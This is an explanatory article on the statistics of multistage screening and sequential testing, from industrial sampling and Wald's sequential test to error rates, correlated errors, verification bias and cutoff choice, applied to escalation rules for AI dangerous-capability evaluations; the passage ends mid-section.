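# Statistical design of multistage screening and sequential testing, and its use in escalation rules for AI risk evaluations

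## Two kinds of staged testing and the errors they can make

Staged testing means examining cases in steps, with the result of each step deciding whether the next takes place. Doctors, factory inspectors and drug researchers use it because good evidence is expensive and most cases do not need much of it. The term covers two designs. In multistage screening, a tester applies different tests of rising cost to a shrinking set of cases. In sequential testing, a tester gathers observations of one kind, on one question, until the data satisfy a stopping rule fixed in advance.

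Suppose an AI developer produces 200 versions of a model in a year, counting the snapshots it saves during training and the variants it tunes for particular uses. It wants to know which of them could help a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. An automated set of 100 tasks scores each version overnight. An expert study, in which biologists watch novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure with the model's help, takes weeks, and the developer can pay for only 30. It therefore needs an escalation rule, which specifies in advance which results send a case to the next stage. Several developers have published rules roughly like this. The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

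### Different tests, or more of the same test

The developer uses the automated task set as a screening test and the expert study as a confirmatory test, which is more expensive but which the developer trusts more. Only versions that reach a cutoff on the task set, say 40 tasks solved out of 100, go on to the biologists. This saves the experts' time on the many versions that score below the cutoff. But a dangerous version that scores 35 also skips the expert study, so no later stage can correct the mistake.

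Sequential testing saves effort within a single case. Statistician Peter Armitage's encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* defines the field by the fact that the decision whether to stop at any stage depends on the observations already made. In one of his examples, a physician comparing two drugs may want to end the trial once the data show a convincing difference. Checking the results repeatedly makes it more likely that a striking difference will appear by chance, and the stopping rule has to allow for that.

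Results also have to arrive quickly. Armitage points out that nobody can run a sequential analysis of a social policy whose effects take five years to appear. Automated tasks meet this condition easily. An expert study meets it only if the novices take part one at a time or in small batches, and the biologists score each attempt promptly.

The two designs are easy to combine. The developer could stop running tasks on a version once it is clear whether the score will fall above or below the cutoff, which might take 50 tasks for a weak version and nearly all 100 for a borderline one. The cutoff would still determine which versions get an expert study. In each study, the developer could admit novices one at a time and stop when their results are decisive.

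### Counting the errors

In a test of this kind, the tester can err by passing a dangerous case as safe (a miss, or false negative) or by flagging a safe case as dangerous (a false alarm, or false positive).

Suppose 10 of the 200 versions are dangerous. The prevalence, the share of tested cases that are dangerous, is 5%. If the automated tasks flag 9 of those 10, their sensitivity is 90%, and there is one miss. If they clear 171 of the 190 safe versions, their specificity is also 90%, and there are 19 false alarms. The biologists receive the 28 flagged versions, which just fits the budget of 30.

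Sensitivity describes only dangerous versions and specificity only safe ones, so neither gives the probability that a flagged version is dangerous. The developer can calculate that from the odds before the screen and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A flag has probability 0.9 for a dangerous version and 0.1 for a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Before the screen, the odds that a version was dangerous were 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 19 for a flagged version, which matches the 9 dangerous and 19 safe versions in the biologists' pile.

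Likelihood ratios also let evidence build up one observation at a time. Suppose a novice completes the procedure 60% of the time with a dangerous version and 20% of the time with a safe one. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3 in favor of "dangerous", and each failure has one of 0.4/0.8 = 1/2. If the attempts are independent, two successes and a failure have a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 1/2 = 4.5.

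### From factory lots to naval shells

Both designs took their modern statistical form in industry and war. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked on inspection for the Bell telephone system, where a buyer had to accept or reject a whole lot of parts after inspecting a few of them. Their paper *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to give the buyer a specified level of protection at the lowest inspection expense. They named the two errors after the people who suffer from them. The consumer's risk is the probability of a miss, which is accepting a lot as bad as the buyer will tolerate. The producer's risk is the probability of a false alarm, which is rejecting a lot of normal quality because of its sample.

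*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) shows that a smaller initial sample can lead to more inspection overall because it causes more false alarms. One example has lots of 1,000 pieces, with a tolerated limit of 3% defective, a normal rate of 0.45% and a consumer's risk of 10%. An inspector can meet that standard by examining 75 pieces and allowing no defects, but normal lots then fail 28.7% of the time. Each failed lot needs a full inspection, which raises the average to 340 pieces per lot. Examining 170 pieces and allowing two defects cuts the producer's risk to 4.2% and the average to 205 pieces. With 325 pieces and six allowed defects, normal lots almost never fail, but the average rises again to 325.

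Double sampling improved on this by letting the inspector hesitate. There are two limits. If the first sample contains no more defects than the lower limit, the inspector accepts the lot; if it contains more than the upper limit, the inspector goes through every remaining piece. In between, the inspector draws a second sample and compares the combined count with the upper limit. Across the part of the tables that the Bell companies found most useful, this generally saved more than 10% of the inspection work compared with single sampling, and sometimes as much as 50%. (Dodge and Romig call the full inspection "screening", where medicine uses the word for the cheap first test.)

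The second sample gives a bad lot another chance to pass. In one worked example, a lot with 5% defective items has a 5.8% chance of acceptance on the first sample and a further 4.2% on the second, for a total of the permitted 10%. If the plan had allowed the full 10% on the first sample, the second would have pushed the total over the limit.

The scheme already uses both kinds of staging. Doubtful lots get a second sample, which adds more evidence of the same kind, and lots that fail get a full inspection, which takes much more work. Dodge and Romig assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect, so the full inspection is a perfect confirmatory test. Few other fields have such a test, and no expert study of an AI model is one.

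Double sampling allows only one interim decision. During the Second World War, the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked on military problems, developed tests that allow a decision after every observation. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes an account by Friedman, an economist in the group. The Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, and the standard method was to fire a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, and count the wins. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, told the group's director, W. Allen Wallis, that this was wasteful because a seasoned ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly worse, or better than anyone had hoped.

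Wallis and Friedman suspected that a formal rule could capture what the officer saw, and that such a rule might beat the best fixed-size test. Friedman thought it might be a bigger idea than either of them would ever have again. They doubted that they could finish the mathematics quickly, so they took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces Wallis's memory that Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. Wald phoned the next day to concede that the idea was logical, though he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that tests of this kind did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to build them.

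The sequential probability ratio test multiplies likelihood ratios as the data come in and stops when the product leaves a set range. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) explains that the investigator chooses both error risks beforehand.

According to his biography in MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, Wald found the first general solution to sequential testing in 1943, but Walter Bartky in Chicago had worked on the problem before him and George Barnard in England worked on it at the same time. Alan Turing had independently arrived at the same idea in 1940 or 1941, during secret codebreaking work. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), by his wartime assistant, describes how Turing added up the logarithms of likelihood ratios to choose between hypotheses.

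Turing also noticed that the ratio against a true hypothesis is, on average, exactly 1. In the expert study, if the version is safe, a novice succeeds with probability 0.2, which multiplies the evidence for danger by 3, and fails with probability 0.8, which halves it. The average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 1. Good notes that this result is equivalent to an identity that Wald published in 1944 and used in ways Turing had not foreseen.

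### Which claim has to be disproved

The fixed-size test that Schuyler disliked came from the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, as do the terms below. In statistics, a hypothesis is a claim about the probabilities that produce the data, such as "novices succeed 20% of the time with this version". The null hypothesis is the claim that the tester keeps unless the data provide strong enough evidence against it. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one.

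Suppose an expert study has 20 novices, and the null hypothesis is that the version is safe, with a success rate of 20%. If the null hypothesis is true, nine or more successes would occur 1% of the time, so a tester who flags the version at nine successes has a type I error rate of 1%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. Here the power is 94% against a version with a 60% success rate, but only 40% against one with a 40% success rate. Power therefore depends on how dangerous the version is, and any single power figure is calculated for a particular alternative.

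A type I error is a false alarm only when the null hypothesis is "safe", as it has been so far. Many textbooks treat the two terms as synonyms, and Coleman's lecture describes a type I error as a "false positive". A tester can also start from "dangerous" and require evidence before clearing anything. In this kind of test, called a rule-out test, a type I error means clearing something dangerous, and a false alarm is a type II error.

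| Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error | Power is the same as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version is safe | False alarm | Miss | Sensitivity |
| The version is dangerous | Miss | False alarm | Specificity |

A promise of "a type I error rate of 1%" in a safety report could mean very few false alarms or very few misses, and readers need to know the null hypothesis to tell which. The meanings of "miss" and "false alarm" don't depend on the null hypothesis.

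The choice of null hypothesis can also change whether a version is released, even when the data are identical. The same 20-novice study can be run as a rule-out test, with the null hypothesis that the success rate is 60%. If that were the true rate, six or fewer novices would succeed 0.65% of the time, and seven or fewer 2.1% of the time, so a tester who will accept a 1% chance of a miss clears the version at six successes or fewer. If seven novices succeed, the version is released under the first test, which flags it only at nine or more successes, but not under the rule-out test.

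The gap widens when the study is small. With only five novices and the same 1% limit, the tester who starts from "safe" needs four successes to raise the alarm, and misses 66% of the versions with a 60% success rate. The tester who starts from "dangerous" cannot clear any version, because even five failures in a row would happen slightly more than 1% of the time with a dangerous one. A small study therefore favors release when the null hypothesis is "safe" and blocks it when the null hypothesis is "dangerous", so a developer who wants to release has a reason to pay for a larger study only in the second case.

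A test with 2% power would catch two dangerous cases in a hundred. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, wrote that an experiment with that power and a 1% type I error rate is "not worth performing", and complained that experimenters often overlooked low power.

Neyman's principle was that the tester should decide which error is more important to avoid, then choose the null hypothesis so that this error is the type I error, whose rate the test controls directly. His example was a food additive tested on mice. The manufacturer most wants to avoid wrongly concluding that the chemical causes cancer, and so tests the hypothesis that it is harmless. A consumer would instead test the hypothesis that it is carcinogenic. Neyman regarded the choice as subjective, and mathematics cannot settle it. An AI developer that evaluates its own models is in the manufacturer's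 position, though much of the harm from a missed danger falls on the public.

Regulators have not settled on one null hypothesis either. US agencies that check whether a formerly radioactive site is clean enough to release use two scenarios, and EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026) has a separate table of decision errors for each. The surveyor presumes that the site exceeds the limit under Scenario A and that it meets the limit under Scenario B. The EPA Science Advisory Board supported including Scenario B. The glossary to an earlier edition, EPA's *MARSSIM Glossary* (2000), describes the type I error rate as reflecting how much evidence the decision maker wants before giving up the null hypothesis. By that reading, whoever disputes the null hypothesis has to bring the evidence, and the type I error rate sets how much they need.

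For dangerous capabilities, the case for the rule-out test is stronger, because a miss can cause irreversible harm, while a false alarm wastes time and money. The tester has to choose the level of danger to rule out (60% in the example), since no finite study can show that a risk is zero. The test is also too expensive to run on every version, because the developer has 200 versions and money for only 30 studies. If the developer runs it only on the versions that the screen flags, the other 172 are released on the basis of the automated tasks alone. One of those 172 is dangerous, and even a rigorous expert study cannot catch it because that version never reaches the study.

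## The error rates of a chain of tests

If a developer escalates only the versions that a screen has flagged, the chain catches a dangerous version only when every stage flags it. The chain's sensitivity is therefore at most that of its least sensitive stage. A safe version also causes a false alarm only when every stage flags it, so the chain raises no more false alarms than its most specific stage would raise alone. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives both limits, which hold however the tests are related.

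The exact sensitivity of a two-stage chain is the screen's sensitivity multiplied by the study's sensitivity among the dangerous versions that the screen has flagged. Testers seldom know the second figure. They usually know the study's sensitivity among all dangerous versions, and the two figures are equal only if the tests err independently given the true state. Under that condition, a miss by one test on a dangerous version does not change the probability that the other test misses it, and the same holds for false alarms on safe versions.

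If the tests err independently, their sensitivities multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates (the share of safe versions each test flags). Sensitivity therefore falls quickly as the chain gets longer. A chain of five tests that each catch 95% of dangerous versions catches only 77% of them.

### The 200 versions again

Suppose the developer lowers the cutoff on its automated tasks, which raises the screen's sensitivity to 95% and lowers its specificity to 80%. The expert study has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Scoring a version on the tasks costs 1 unit, and an expert study costs 100. We assume for now that the developer can pay for more than 30 studies.

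On average, the screen flags 9.5 of the 10 dangerous versions and 38 of the 190 safe ones, so 47.5 versions go to the biologists. A fifth of these are dangerous. The study then flags 90% of the 9.5 dangerous versions, or 8.55, and 2% of the 38 safe ones, or 0.76. About 92% of the versions that both tests flag are therefore dangerous. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratios, 4.75 for a flag from the screen and 45 for one from the study, gives the same answer.

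The chain misses 1.45 dangerous versions on average. The screen clears 0.5 of them, and the expert study clears the other 0.95. A version that the screen flags and the study clears still has a 2.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.3% for one that the screen clears. A developer that treats the study's result as final would overlook this difference.

The screen costs 200 and the studies cost 4,750, for a total of 4,950. Studying all 200 versions without a screen would cost 20,000 and miss 1 dangerous version instead of 1.45.

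The developer could also flag a version if either test is positive. Doctors call this "believing the positive", and the chain's rule "believing the negative". A dangerous version goes unflagged only if both tests miss it, which under independence happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. A safe version has to pass both tests, so specificity falls to 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4%. Only the 152.5 versions that the screen clears need an expert study, since the rest are already flagged.

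| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous versions missed | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 95% | 80% | 0.50 | 38 | 200 |
| Study every version | 90% | 98% | 1.00 | 3.8 | 20,000 |
| Flag if both are positive | 85.5% | 99.6% | 1.45 | 0.76 | 4,950 |
| Flag if either is positive | 99.5% | 78.4% | 0.05 | 41 | 15,450 |

The last row looks very safe, with one miss in every 200 dangerous versions. That figure depends heavily on independence.

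### When both tests miss the same versions

Analysts often assume for convenience that the tests in a chain are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* points out that this assumption simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 dangerous versions reveal their ability only under a style of prompting that neither the automated tasks nor the novices use, so both tests always miss them. Among the other 960, the tests err independently, and each test's overall sensitivity is the same as before. In each cell below, the first number assumes full independence and the second includes the shared cause.

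| | Study flags | Study clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen flags** | 855 → 891 | 95 → 59 | 950 |
| **Screen clears** | 45 → 9 | 5 → 41 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under the either-positive rule, misses rise from 5 to 41. The screen alone would miss 50, so the expert study, which costs a hundred times as much per version, now catches only 9 of them.

The chain's sensitivity, however, rises slightly, from 85.5% to 89.1%, because more of the screen's misses are versions that the study would have cleared anyway. In the extreme case, the screen flags every version that the study would flag, and the chain reaches the same verdicts as studying all 200 versions for a quarter of the cost. But its false alarms also rise from 0.76 to 3.8, as many as studying every version would produce. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*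 (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes how shared misses hurt the either-positive rule and shared false alarms hurt the chain.

A screen at the start of a chain should therefore err on the same cases as the costly test, while a second opinion should err on different ones. However, the table's favorable result for chains assumes that each test's sensitivity is fixed. If the developer measured those sensitivities on dangerous versions it already knew about, the sample probably contained few of the hidden kind, so both tests miss more dangerous versions than their stated sensitivities imply.

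In practice, tests often make errors on the same cases. Fanshawe and colleagues analyzed patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the tests' errors were independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity to 99%, but it stayed at 90% because both tests missed the same patient. The second test also added 48 false positives among 1,299 people without cancer. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it rests on only ten cancers (the 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98%), and repeating an identical test is about the least independent check available.

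Developing tests separately doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had students at two universities write 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. The students worked from one specification and didn't discuss the work with each other. Across a million test cases, every program was right more than 99% of the time and six never failed. But joint failures were far more common than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once.

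AI evaluations increasingly use language models as judges, and these judges also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' choices between two responses with trusted answers. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For ten small open-weight judges the correlation was 0.21, so they carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

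Evidence is mixed on how to choose a more independent judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. In Hossain and colleagues' data, changing the developer made little difference for frontier judges, while pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight one cut the correlation to 0.07. However, the small judges were much less accurate, and on one of the two datasets a panel of only the three frontier judges was more accurate than the mixed panel (93.3% versus 91.5%).

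Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, built a chain of this sort in which a cheap model called Jev graded answers first and passed its uncertain verdicts to a language model that cost 16 to 325 times as much. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, whereas independence would predict about 50%. The chain saved a lot of money, but even with thresholds chosen in hindsight it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, as one would expect when a screen and the test after it make similar errors.

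Agreement between tests is poor evidence that they have no shared blind spot. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), an agreement check cannot find a shared error that is internally consistent, because the error produces no contradiction. The developer therefore needs some way to learn the truth about individual versions, including those its screen has cleared.

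### Auditing what the screen has cleared

In the chain, the biologists study only flagged versions, so the developer has no data for the bottom row of the two-by-two table and cannot properly estimate the screen's sensitivity. If it uses only the studied versions, its estimate will be 100%, because the screen flagged every version known to be dangerous. Statisticians call this verification bias.

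The distortion can be large even when some cleared cases are checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a cancer scan given to 500 people. The scan is abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. It is normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But each biopsy in the normal group represents ten people, and each one in the abnormal group represents only 1.33. Weighting the results gives about 67 cancers that the scan caught and 50 that it missed, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

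This correction, which Begg and Greenes devised, assumes that only the screen's result influenced which cases got the definitive test. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues warn in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that nobody can check this assumption from the data at hand. The developer can make it true by picking cleared versions for expert study at random. If staff pick the ones that worry them, the weights no longer apply. The share of flagged versions that prove dangerous is unbiased without correction, as long as only the screen's result decides which versions get studied.

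Using a cheaper check for the cleared group causes a bias of its own. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple arm-straightening test for elbow fractures, in which patients who failed the test got an X-ray and most of those who passed got a phone call about a week later. When de Groot and colleagues used the results from the 181 patients who had passed but were X-rayed anyway, the test's estimated reliability in ruling out fractures fell below the desired 97%.

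Suppose the screen flags 48 versions and clears 152, and the study finds 9 dangerous versions among the 48. Suppose also, for now, that the study makes no errors. The developer also commissions studies of 60 randomly chosen cleared versions, so each of the 60 represents about 2.5 cleared versions. If none of the 60 is dangerous, the estimate of the screen's sensitivity is 100%. If one is, the estimate is 9/(9 + 2.5), or 78%, and if two are, it is 64%.

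A single result should not move an estimate that far, but Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published work. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the women it checked. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

An audit that finds no dangerous versions should therefore be reported with an upper bound on the fraction of cleared versions that are dangerous. If that fraction is *p*, 60 random audits find none with probability (1 − *p*)^60. This probability is 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound is 4.9%. The "rule of three" approximates the bound as 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who might otherwise call a technique safe because they have seen no adverse events. At a rate of 5%,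 a screen that clears 152 versions a year would let through seven or eight dangerous ones, nearly as many as the study found.

The bound is somewhat tighter for this batch, because the developer has already examined 60 of the 152 versions. If the batch had contained six dangerous versions, the audit would have missed all of them only 4.6% of the time. With five, it would have missed them all 7.8% of the time, so the developer can rule out six but not five. The screen's sensitivity could still be as low as 9 in 14, or 64%.

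The 60 audits use 6,000 units, more than the whole chain. Using the screen's results to choose which versions to audit also does little to reduce the auditing needed to measure its sensitivity. McNamee (2002), in *Optimal designs of two‐stage studies for estimation of sensitivity*, calculated that when 5% of cases are positive, using a cheap test to choose whom to verify can reduce the variance of the sensitivity estimate by at most 5%, compared with choosing at random. At low prevalence, verifying equal fractions of the flagged and cleared groups is close to optimal for estimating sensitivity, but it is a poor way to catch dangerous versions.

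One response is to use other knowledge, such as the record of similar screens, to form a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, argues that analysts should do this openly, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. A developer that has never tested a comparable system has little such knowledge, so its choice of prior would largely determine the answer.

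Another weakness of the audit is that it can uncover only the dangerous versions that the study recognizes. With the shared cause in the two-by-two table, the study flags 9 of the 50 dangerous versions that the screen cleared. Even if the developer audited every cleared version, it would calculate the screen's sensitivity as 891/900, or 99%, when the true figure is 95%. More audits of the same kind would not correct this. The developer would need a check that fails for different reasons, such as specialists who try other ways of drawing out the hidden ability.

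### Estimates made after a pass

Another bias affects the scores of cases that get through a stage. Take a version that can solve 38% of tasks like those in the screen, and suppose the cutoff is 40 out of 100. It reaches the cutoff a little over a third of the time, on lucky runs, and its average score on those runs is about 43. Anyone who looks only at escalated versions will see scores that are too high. Running a fresh set of tasks on the escalated versions removes the bias. (Stopping a single trial early because of striking results creates a similar one.)

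The problem also arises when a developer is choosing which screen to use. It might try several task sets on model versions it knows are dangerous, keep the one that catches the most, test that one on further versions and pool the results. *Correcting for bias in the selection and validation of informative diagnostic tests* (Robertson, Prevost and Bowden, 2015) simulated this for medical tests. Three candidates each had a true sensitivity of 70%. Each was tried on 50 known cases and had to detect at least 35, and the best was then tried on 50 more. The pooled estimate averaged 73%. With four slightly weaker candidates, the average error grew to 4.7 percentage points. Part of the bias comes from the cutoff and part from picking the best candidate, so bias remains even when at least one candidate almost always passes.

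Using only the second-stage data avoids the bias but discards half the evidence. Robertson and colleagues derive a more efficient estimate that uses both stages and is still unbiased for tests that pass. Suppose a developer's only candidate task set must catch at least 6 of 10 dangerous versions to reach the second stage. It catches 8 in the first stage and 4 of another 10 in the second. The pooled estimate is 60% (12/20), and the estimate from the second stage alone is 40%.

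To correct the estimate, the developer keeps the total of 12 and considers every split of it between the stages that would have let the task set through. The second stage's contribution, *y*, could have been from 2 to 6. The developer weights each *y* by the number of ways to choose *y* of the 10 second-stage versions multiplied by the number of ways to choose the other 12 − *y* from the 10 first-stage versions. The weighted average of *y* is 5.4, so the corrected sensitivity is 54%.

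Robertson and colleagues applied their method to a questionnaire about family history of disease. The question chosen to identify women at higher risk of breast cancer had a sensitivity of 73.1% in the first stage and 63.6% in the second. The original researchers found no significant difference between the stages and pooled them, which gives 68.8%. The correction lowers this to 66.2%. The original test was unlikely to detect the bias because there were so few cases. The second-stage sensitivity would have had to fall to about 36% for the difference to be significant. The correction changed nothing for the questions chosen for diabetes, heart disease and bowel cancer.

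## Where to set the cutoff at each stage

To decide where to set the screen's cutoff, the developer has to put misses and false alarms on one scale of cost.

### One test and one cutoff

Suppose a version scores *x* on a test. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the probability density of that score among dangerous versions, *f*₀(*x*) the density among safe ones, and *p* the prevalence. Among all versions that score *x*, the ratio of dangerous to safe is *p* *f*₁(*x*) to (1 − *p*) *f*₀(*x*). Clearing them costs the first quantity times the cost of a miss, and flagging them costs the second times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

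*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) > (1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the score. If it rises steadily with the score, the rule gives a single cutoff. If scores vary much more among dangerous versions than among safe ones, a very low score can also be a sign of danger, so a single cutoff is no longer the best rule.

*Optimal Data-driven Policies for Disease Screening under Noisy Biomarker Measurement*, by Sadeghzadeh, Bish and Bish, uses an equivalent form of the rule for newborn screening. A newborn is flagged for cystic fibrosis when the estimated probability of disease is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed case.

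In this example, the screen's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for safe versions and on 2 for dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio of a score *x* is then e^(2*x* − 2). The prevalence is 5%, a false alarm wastes one expert study, and a miss is as bad as wasting 100 studies. The screen should therefore flag a version when its likelihood ratio exceeds 19 × 1/100 = 0.19, which puts the cutoff score at 1 + ½ ln 0.19, or about 0.17. This cutoff flags any version with at least a 1 in 101 chance of being dangerous, which includes 97% of dangerous versions and 43% of safe ones.

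A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, gives the same answer. Lowering the cutoff slightly past *x* raises sensitivity in proportion to *f*₁(*x*) and the false-alarm rate in proportion to *f*₀(*x*), so the curve's slope at that cutoff is the likelihood ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*). The optimal cutoff is where this slope equals the right-hand side of the rule.

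The National Academies' cancer-screening appendix, *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, gives an example in which a miss shortens survival by half a year and a false alarm shortens it by a twentieth of a year. At 10% prevalence, the best cutoff is where the ROC curve has a slope of 0.90, and the test catches 80% of cases with a 17% false-alarm rate. At 1% prevalence, the best cutoff moves to a slope of 9.9, where the same test catches only 42% of cases, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

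Many medical researchers ignore the relative losses from misses and false alarms and choose the cutoff that maximizes Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index peaks where the likelihood ratio is 1. In the example, that is a score of 1, where sensitivity and specificity are both 84%. Over 200 versions, this cutoff misses 1.6 dangerous ones on average and raises 30 false alarms. The total loss is equivalent to 189 studies, compared with 116 for the cutoff of 0.17.

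*Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes Youden's J as giving false positives and false negatives equal weight, which is true of the two error rates but not of individual errors. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that using the index means treating a miss as being as bad as (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms, where *p* is the prevalence. A miss therefore counts as much as three false alarms at 25% prevalence, but only a third of a false alarm at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist caring less about missing lung cancer in men than in women because more men have it. He accepts the index in some settings, such as screening for a rare disease when a positive result only leads to a doctor's visit.

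*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) compared the two methods on COVID-19 antibody tests. When the errors had unequal costs, the cost-based cutoff reduced the estimated cost of misclassification by up to 63%.

### When a flag leads to another test

A flag from the developer's screen only sends a version to the expert study, so it prevents a miss only if the study then catches the danger. Escalation uses one study whether the version is safe or dangerous. With a study sensitivity of 90%, the net benefit of escalating a dangerous version is 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 studies. The required likelihood ratio therefore rises from 0.19 to 19/89 = 0.21, and the cutoff rises from 0.17 to 0.23.

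A weaker second test therefore justifies a higher screening cutoff, because escalation achieves less. The choice depends on the study's sensitivity for versions right at the cutoff, which may be lower than its average sensitivity. If the study catches only half of those borderline versions, the cutoff rises to 0.53.

The prevalence and the cost of a miss have much larger effects. The table assumes a study sensitivity of 90% throughout.

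| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in studies | Cutoff | Dangerous versions escalated | Safe versions escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1.43 | 71% | 8% |
| 5% | 100 | 0.23 | 96% | 41% |
| 5% | 1,000 | −0.93 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 2.61 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 1.40 | 73% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.25 | 96% | 40% |

At a prevalence of 0.5% and a loss of 100 per miss, the screen with the lowest expected loss clears more than a quarter of the dangerous versions. Keeping the old cutoff of 0.23 would catch more of them, but would take about 300 studies for each additional one caught. These results hold only if the prevalence is actually 0.5%.

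Doctors face the same trade-off when screening for an inherited form of high cholesterol. *Modelling a two-stage adult population screen for autosomal dominant familial hypercholesterolaemia* considers a cholesterol test followed by gene sequencing. With a cutoff of 5.0 mmol/L, the cholesterol test detects 35% of carriers and has a 7% false-positive rate. Lowering the cutoff to 4.0 raises detection to 65% and the false-positive rate to 35%. In a population of 100,000 with 347 carriers, the lower cutoff finds about 104 more carriers but requires about 28,000 more sequencing tests, or some 270 for each extra carrier.

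Measurement error in the screen also causes more safe versions to be escalated. *A Bayes Decision Theoretic Approach to the Optimal Design of Screens* (Laws, 1997) treats a screening measurement with error as one with a larger variance. If error doubles the variance of both bell curves in the example, the best cutoff still catches 96% of dangerous versions, but it escalates 65% of safe ones instead of 41%.

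Developers will rarely know how many studies it is worth running to avoid one miss. Smits argues that they don't need an exact ratio, only a sense of which error is more important to avoid. That seems too imprecise for this example, because someone who knows only that the number is between 10 and 1,000 could defend any sensitivity from 71% to 99.8%.

A developer can act on such a range by minimizing its largest possible regret, which is the extra cost of not having known the true figure. For example, escalating a version with a 1% chance of being dangerous costs one study and saves an expected 0.09 to 9 studies, depending on the cost of a miss. The largest possible regret is 0.91 of a study for escalating and 8 studies for clearing the version, so the developer should escalate. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues use the same criterion when they know the probability of disease only as an interval.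 Their formulas amount to flagging a newborn when the midpoint of the interval reaches the usual threshold. A midpoint depends mostly on the top of the range (between 10 and 1,000 it is 505), so the method mostly shifts the argument to how high the range should go.

The developer can also start from a cutoff and work out how bad a miss would have to be to justify it. At 5% prevalence, a screen with a cutoff of 1 makes sense only if a miss is about as bad as having to run 22 studies. Stating that figure would let outsiders dispute it.

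### Clear, escalate or flag outright

Some scores are so high that an expert study would add little. A design with two cutoffs clears versions that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one without further testing, and escalates the rest. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the two corresponding probability cutoffs for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat a patient without testing.

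The extra option requires one more cost. Suppose that restricting a safe version for good costs 20 studies, and that the expert study has a specificity of 98%. If a version is dangerous with probability *q*, the expected costs are

- clear: 100*q*
- escalate: 1 + 10*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*)
- flag outright: 20(1 − *q*).

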